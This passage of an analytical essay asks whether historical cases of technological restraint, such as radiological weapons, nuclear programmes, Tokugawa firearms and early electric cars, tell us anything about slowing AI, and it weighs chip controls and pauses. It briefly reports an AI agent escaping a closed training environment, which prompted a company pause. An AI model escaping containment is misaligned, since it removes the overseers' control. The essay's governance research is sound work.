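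This reply is reasonable, but it does not show how much the culture mattered. Gietelink Oldenziel responded by asking for numbers, and argued that the causal chain from cranking and short journeys to femininity to lower sales had too many links and probably too weak an effect. The battery explanation is also limited, because recent gains in energy density show how much room there was for progress, but not how buyers in 1910 weighed range against price, noise or image.

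Sales records might help distinguish between the explanations. If people who drove only short distances in town still switched to petrol when an electric car cost about the same, limited range would be a poor explanation for their choice. If these drivers kept buying electric cars while others stopped, batteries would look like the main cause.

Electric cars were at most delayed. They were on sale, but thousands of separate buyers chose something else. Nobody decided to withhold the technology, so the case provides little evidence about whether a government or an industry could do so.

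### Tokugawa guns, Ottoman presses and Chinese ships

Maas's oldest example in this group is a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. The story is best known from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. Perrin describes how the shogunate then brought gunmaking under central control, licensed the smiths and ordered fewer and fewer guns, until Japan had largely gone back to the sword. His reasons for the change include the sword's symbolic importance to the samurai and the difficulty of invading Japan.

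Even in Perrin's account, the shogunate restricted gun production gradually and never formally abolished guns. David Howell's "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) shows that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to hunt and to drive wild animals from their crops. The authorities registered and licensed these guns, and samurai continued to study gunnery, which looks much more like gun control than like a society giving up the gun.

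Japanese firearms still changed much less over these two centuries than European ones did. But Japan was at peace for most of that time, and its rulers had little reason to pay for better weapons. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and its domestic rivals hurried to buy modern arms. This fits the view that competition pushes rivals to adopt new weapons and that a long peace can suspend that pressure. The slowdown was also limited to one country, since gunmakers elsewhere carried on as before.

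Sandberg urges similar caution about two other popular examples. One is the Ottoman Empire's supposed ban on printing, which is said to have lasted until 1727. He finds little evidence of a comprehensive ban and suggests that the story may owe more to Europeans trying to explain the empire's assumed backwardness. The other is a series of Chinese bans on overseas trade between 1371 and 1727. These were meant to fight piracy and insurgency and were also linked to the politics of tribute, and their purpose and severity changed from one dynasty to the next. They restricted voyages and trade, and affected shipbuilding technology only indirectly.

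In the popular version of all three examples, a ruler rejects a useful invention for centuries. Closer study finds partial rules that people enforced unevenly. Survivorship bias hides real cases, as Maas says, but people may also keep repeating a doubtful case because the story is memorable. A researcher who corrects only for survivorship bias will count too many cases.

### One country or the whole world?

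A reader of Maas's essay raised an objection that applies well beyond Japan. Many of the examples involve setbacks in one or two countries. Most people accept that a policy or an interruption could slow a technology in one place, but they doubt that this would slow it much overall, since it might only handicap one competitor relative to the others.

The objection is serious for the nuclear cases. Neither South Africa's decision to disarm nor the decisions of countries that stopped earlier removed the bomb from the world. Many such national decisions can limit how widely a weapon spreads without preventing it from existing. Sandberg's review is consistent with this, since he concludes that none of the bans he considered was watertight.

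The radiological programmes provide a partial answer, because one country's choices affected another's. Potter and colleagues find that information about the American programme was a prime motive for the Soviet one, and that the end of the American programme contributed to the Soviet programme's decline. If a leading country stops, its followers may lose one of their main reasons to continue. But luck played a part. American intelligence had poor information about the Soviet programme, so spending more seemed less urgent. With better information, Washington might have continued for longer, and Moscow might have responded.

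### Were the abandoned projects just bad ideas?

A critic could accept all this and still say that these governments showed ordinary good sense, because cancelling a weapon that costs too much and does too little is no harder than cancelling any other poor investment.

Maas replies that motives were mixed, and that risks, treaties or public pressure did matter in a few cases. He concludes that a technology can be stopped for reasons other than a belief that it won't work, so law and policy have more places to intervene.

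Britain's decision on radiological weapons shows the value and the limits of this reply. King finds moral and political aversion alongside the technical and financial problems, and argues that leading scientists' attitudes were among the most important reasons Britain never went as far as the United States. British scientists were sceptical from early on, while several prominent Americans were enthusiastic, so whether a weapon looked like a bad idea depended partly on which scientists the government consulted.

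But neither country deployed the weapon, even though the Americans had more money, more radioactive material and more optimistic advisers. Since both programmes failed to produce an arsenal despite such different advice, the weapon's own shortcomings were probably the main reason. Caution may have been one of several motives without making the difference. Windscale's output would have ruled out a large British arsenal even if nobody had worried about bone cancer.

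The test for each motive is whether the decision would have gone the other way without it. Few of the records discussed here can settle that, so below there are separate verdicts on restraint in general and restraint out of caution.

| Case | Feasible? | Did someone powerful want it? | Who decided against it, and why? | How far did it reach? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological weapons | Yes, but inferior to the alternatives | Yes | Governments, mainly over cost and usefulness | All known state programmes | Strong for restraint, weak for caution |
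| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for many states | Yes | Governments, for mixed reasons and sometimes under force | Individual countries | Strong for latecomers, undecided for caution |
| Weather modification | Only in a limited, unreliable form | Yes, during the Vietnam War | The US stopped first, and a treaty followed | Hostile uses, among treaty members | Weak |
| Electric cars | Yes, with short range | Some makers and buyers | Nobody; buyers chose petrol | The evidence concerns the United States | Weak for restraint, undecided for cultural delay |
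| Tokugawa firearms | Yes | Less so in peacetime | The shogunate controlled guns but did not ban them | Japan | Weak as a ban, undecided as delay |

None of the five cases is a clear example of the whole world forgoing a feasible and decisive technology because it was too dangerous. The two strongest are radiological weapons and the atomic bomb. All states have so far declined to deploy radiological weapons, but they had better weapons available. Many states gave up on the atomic bomb even though it had no comparable alternative, but only after others had built it.

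## What does the argument change for research on slowing AI?

Maas's argument gives researchers a reason to raise their estimate of how often people hold technologies back. To forecast what will happen with AI, they also need to judge how closely it resembles the technologies that people restrained. A researcher who sees little resemblance could accept Maas's correction in full and still be as pessimistic about slowing AI as before.

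The two steps are easiest to separate using odds, here the number of technologies that people restrained divided by the number they built:

odds of restraint for AI = observed odds × (q / p) × L

As before, q is the chance that a built technology enters the record and p is the chance that a restrained one does, so q / p corrects for missing records. L, which measures resemblance to AI, is the share of restrained technologies that have AI's main features divided by the share of built technologies that have them.

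In the earlier invented example, a reader found 30 restrained technologies and 630 built ones, and correcting for missing records raised the share of restraint from 4.5% to 30%. Suppose that AI's features occur in 5% of restrained technologies and 45% of built ones. L is then one-ninth, which cancels the correction, and the forecast for AI falls back to 4.5%. If the features instead occur in 15% of restrained technologies and still in 45% of built ones, the forecast is 12.5%.

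Nobody has measured L either. Researchers who estimate it from famous cases may get it badly wrong, because those cases lean towards weapons treaties and may provide little evidence about commercial technologies.

### Where AI differs from the restrained technologies

Maas himself gives reasons to think L is low. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he names three things that seem to have helped one party hold back alone: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, firm control by a single institution, and public aversion. In 2022, he judged that all three were weaker or absent for AI.

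The lack of early profits matters because a nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it flies, so officials can cancel it halfway without taking a product away from customers. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they develop the next. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, describes AI as already enabling new businesses and helping to find medical treatments, and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It also argues for limits on superintelligence.

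In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects this obstacle to grow. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) As the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI, the most visible harms of stopping increase. Investors in new data centres are also already betting on further progress. Barnett would let people keep using existing systems under a halt, which would reduce the harm. This would protect companies' current income, but not the much larger income that investors may expect.

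AI also lacks a single institution that could end its development by moving money elsewhere, as DARPA could with its programme on thinking machines. Several companies are working at the frontier, and Barnett describes the United States and China as the two main powers in AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A leading company can evidently stop for a while on its own, but a temporary pause is not restraint in Maas's sense, and it leaves rivals free to continue. Two proposals that might address this remain open. OpenAI suggested in November that companies agree on shared capability limits. Kaplan (2026), in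 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December with an offer to collaborate and three objections to OpenAI's proposed yardstick.

Public aversion to AI is harder to judge, and Maas's 2022 assessment of it could soon be out of date. Barnett thinks that AI companions, medical advances and the automation of dangerous work could win people over to AI, while job losses and malicious use could turn them against it. He also expects companies to lobby against restraint, and cites one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. A serious accident could change opinion within weeks. Researchers updating Maas's assessment should therefore track support for specific measures over time, since people can dislike AI and still oppose a halt that would leave them worse off.

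### When bans work

Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that have made coordinated bans possible, but he doesn't list them. Sandberg does, based on a wide range of attempts to restrict technology. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when people have strong incentives to get it, and when many parties are involved.

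His examples illustrate these conditions. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, and largely failed because code is easy to copy. Bans on human reproductive cloning appear to have succeeded because hardly anyone wanted it. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites, so officials didn't have to reach the websites themselves. Determined gamblers could get round the rule, but it prevented the growth of an online market aimed at Americans.

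How well AI meets Sandberg's conditions depends on whether a ban covers training new models or running existing ones. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

| Sandberg's condition | Training a leading model | Running a model that already exists |
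|---|---|---|
| Large, visible infrastructure | Met for now | Not met for small clusters |
| Little demand | Not met | Not met |
| A single point of decision | Not met among developers, partly met among chip makers | Not met once copies are public |

Chip makers are AI's closest equivalent to the banks in the gambling case. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and equipment. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

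Better algorithms erode this advantage. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. With the same type of chip and the same training time, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years at the low end of that range, or fewer than 30 after two years at the high end. A ban that relied only on counting chips could therefore become useless fairly soon, so the regime Barnett describes also restricts research.

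Sandberg offers some support for that approach, observing that bans affect research and commercialisation more than they affect a technology itself. Researchers usually work openly, in organisations that try to obey the law, and businesses avoid legal uncertainty. Drug prohibition, for instance, drastically reduced scientific research into recreational drugs while production and use remained widespread. Recalling an AI model that is already public would therefore be hard, but slowing the next one looks more feasible, because developing it takes researchers, money and a company willing to employ them. This advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

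### The levers Maas names

Besides treaties, the levers Maas names are how policymakers perceive AI, the interests of rival institutions, and investment in hardware.

Perception matters partly because believing that AI is inevitable can help make it so. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect human-level AI to transform society feel intense pressure to build it first. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. They want philosophers of history, science and technology to help advise on AI. A better historical record would be useful to such advisers. It would do less to reassure a government that has good intelligence about a rival's programme, because that government's fear comes from the intelligence rather than from a general theory of history.

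Maas says political or bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear programme and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles. Legislators could deliberately try to slow AI in a similar way, for example by requiring two agencies with different priorities to approve a large training run. But infighting inside one government does not slow another, and making decisions harder could also delay safety measures.

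The hardware lever depends on the "hardware lottery", in which a line of research succeeds because it suits the available machines, whatever its merits. Maas suggests that governments could redirect investment so that the available hardware favours some kinds of AI over others. Once manufacturers and programmers have adapted to one kind of chip, switching is expensive. But the industry has already adapted to large neural networks, so a government would now have to pay to reverse that. In Maas's own example, neural networks lost out at first but eventually succeeded, which suggests that unsuitable hardware delays a technology rather than preventing it. Barnett's proposals for hardware are less ambitious and look more practical. He would build location tracking into new chips and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.

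### Have people ever restrained anything this valuable?

Erdil and Besiroglu, the other two founders of Mechanize, had earlier reviewed the arguments about whether AI could produce explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), they considered regulation as a possible obstacle. They pointed out that there is little record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold, because few if any such technologies have existed. The closest parallels they found were the farming methods of the Neolithic Revolution and the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

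England tried to keep its machines from spreading by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people frequently smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints. By the 1840s the laws looked futile, and England repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu find no compelling evidence that regulation could have substantially dampened the growth that such technologies brought. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth from AI, but they don't rule it out, especially if large and visible failures frighten people into acting.

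Missing records could explain part of this finding. Nobody learns that an invention can multiply output until somebody uses it, so historians would have almost no way of recognising one that a society turned down. In the formula, p is close to zero for these technologies. The group is also tiny. If people restrained half of all such technologies, two in a row would still go ahead a quarter of the time. The lack of precedents is therefore weak evidence that restraint is impossible, although it gives no reason to expect restraint.

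But historians have documented England's failure well, so missing records can't explain it away. Nor can they explain away the incentives. A government that expects AI to multiply its economy has a strong reason to build it, however many forgotten projects historians recover. The example is limited because England wanted to use the machines and deny them to others, whereas a country that practices restraint goes without the technology itself. The laws are a closer precedent for export controls on AI chips than for an agreement not to build a more powerful model.

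In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger draws the opposite lesson from American nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Heninger argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules until new plants became uneconomical. Nuclear research also seems to have slowed worldwide, and new reactors are still of types developed before 1970. The American economy kept growing, driven by other industries.

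Heninger disputes the claim that only a global police state could stop AI for long. He points out that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, the cluster typically doesn't just move abroad. Copying a finished technology is much easier than inventing it, so he thinks regulators can prevent innovation more easily than proliferation. He also expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent leave the field. If he is right, chip requirements, which are now falling steeply, would fall more slowly under a ban.

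Nuclear power is a good counterexample to the claim that stopping one technology must wreck everything else, but it is less convincing as evidence that countries can resist the temptation to build AI. A country that builds fewer reactors can get the same electricity from coal or gas, but a country that gives up AI able to do most human work has no obvious substitute. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the incentives for AI to those for nuclear weapons, where countries have coordinated, but imperfectly. Heninger replies that policymakers do not know that AI will deliver what its promoters promise, and that technologies often attract hype. This reply was stronger when he wrote it in 2023 than it is now, because AI is speeding up scientific work.

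Maas disagrees with Erdil and Besiroglu partly about what AI will be worth and to whom, and better archives won't settle that. Historians could still help by sorting cases of restraint according to how much the people who held back expected to gain. If restraint becomes much rarer as the expected gain rises, Maas's general estimate is too optimistic for AI. If it becomes only slightly rarer, Erdil and Besiroglu rely too heavily on the lack of close precedents.

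### Uses of history that do not need a frequency

A precedent can be useful even when AI differs from it in important ways. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and finds that researchers use the comparison in ways that do not require a close match. They take concepts from it for describing competition, learn which policies failed, and use it to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz accepts critics' points that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is mostly software, that private companies lead its development, and that there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

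In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals are unlikely to accept a freeze that locks in one country's lead. A survivorship argument hardly affects this lesson, because it is about how a negotiation went wrong and would be just as useful if the plan were the only one of its kind.

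Hatz also reports doubts about method that apply to both Maas and his critics. Historians cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise, nuclear weapons are a single case, and the surviving record may be biased. The comparison researchers often draw between AI chips and uranium, as physical inputs that governments might control, also has limits. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nothing in nuclear history corresponds to publishing a finished model for anyone to copy.

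That difference makes timing unusually important for AI. Barnett groups the ways governments could lose the option of restraint into four categories: they lose track of the hardware, dangerous models become possible with less computing power, somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics makes restraint too hard. He considers some of these developments almost impossible to reverse. Once a dangerous model exists, for instance, nobody knows how a company could prove to a rival that every copy is gone, whereas South Africa could convincingly dismantle its bombs.

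Barnett finds no clear points of no return, so he recommends acting early to keep the option of stopping AI open. A government could do this without having decided to use that option. For historians, his argument implies that the overall share of technologies that people restrained is too coarse a measure. They should count cases in which people stopped before anyone had a working version separately from cases in which people gave up something that already existed.

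### Citing history for or against a pause

A researcher who cites a historical case should first say what kind of pause the case is meant to inform. A few companies stopping for six months, one country halting large training runs and the whole world abstaining indefinitely are very different. Heninger says most of his evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years, which makes it useful for thinking about a century but much less useful for a thousand years. His nuclear example fits a national halt through regulation better than it fits a treaty between military rivals.

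Anyone who uses history to estimate a probability should also choose the relevant features of AI before looking at how the cases turned out. Otherwise they could easily decide that profitability matters just because they noticed that the profitable technologies went ahead. The same standard applies to pessimists who say that nobody has ever stopped a technology this useful. Their claim is informative only if somebody tried to stop one, or at least seriously considered it, and if a decision to stop would have left a record that researchers could find.

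The forecast should be given as a range, such as the 4.5% to 12.5% in the invented example, with separate adjustments for missing records and for resemblance. Readers who disagree about AI can then change the resemblance adjustment without having to reargue the one for missing records.
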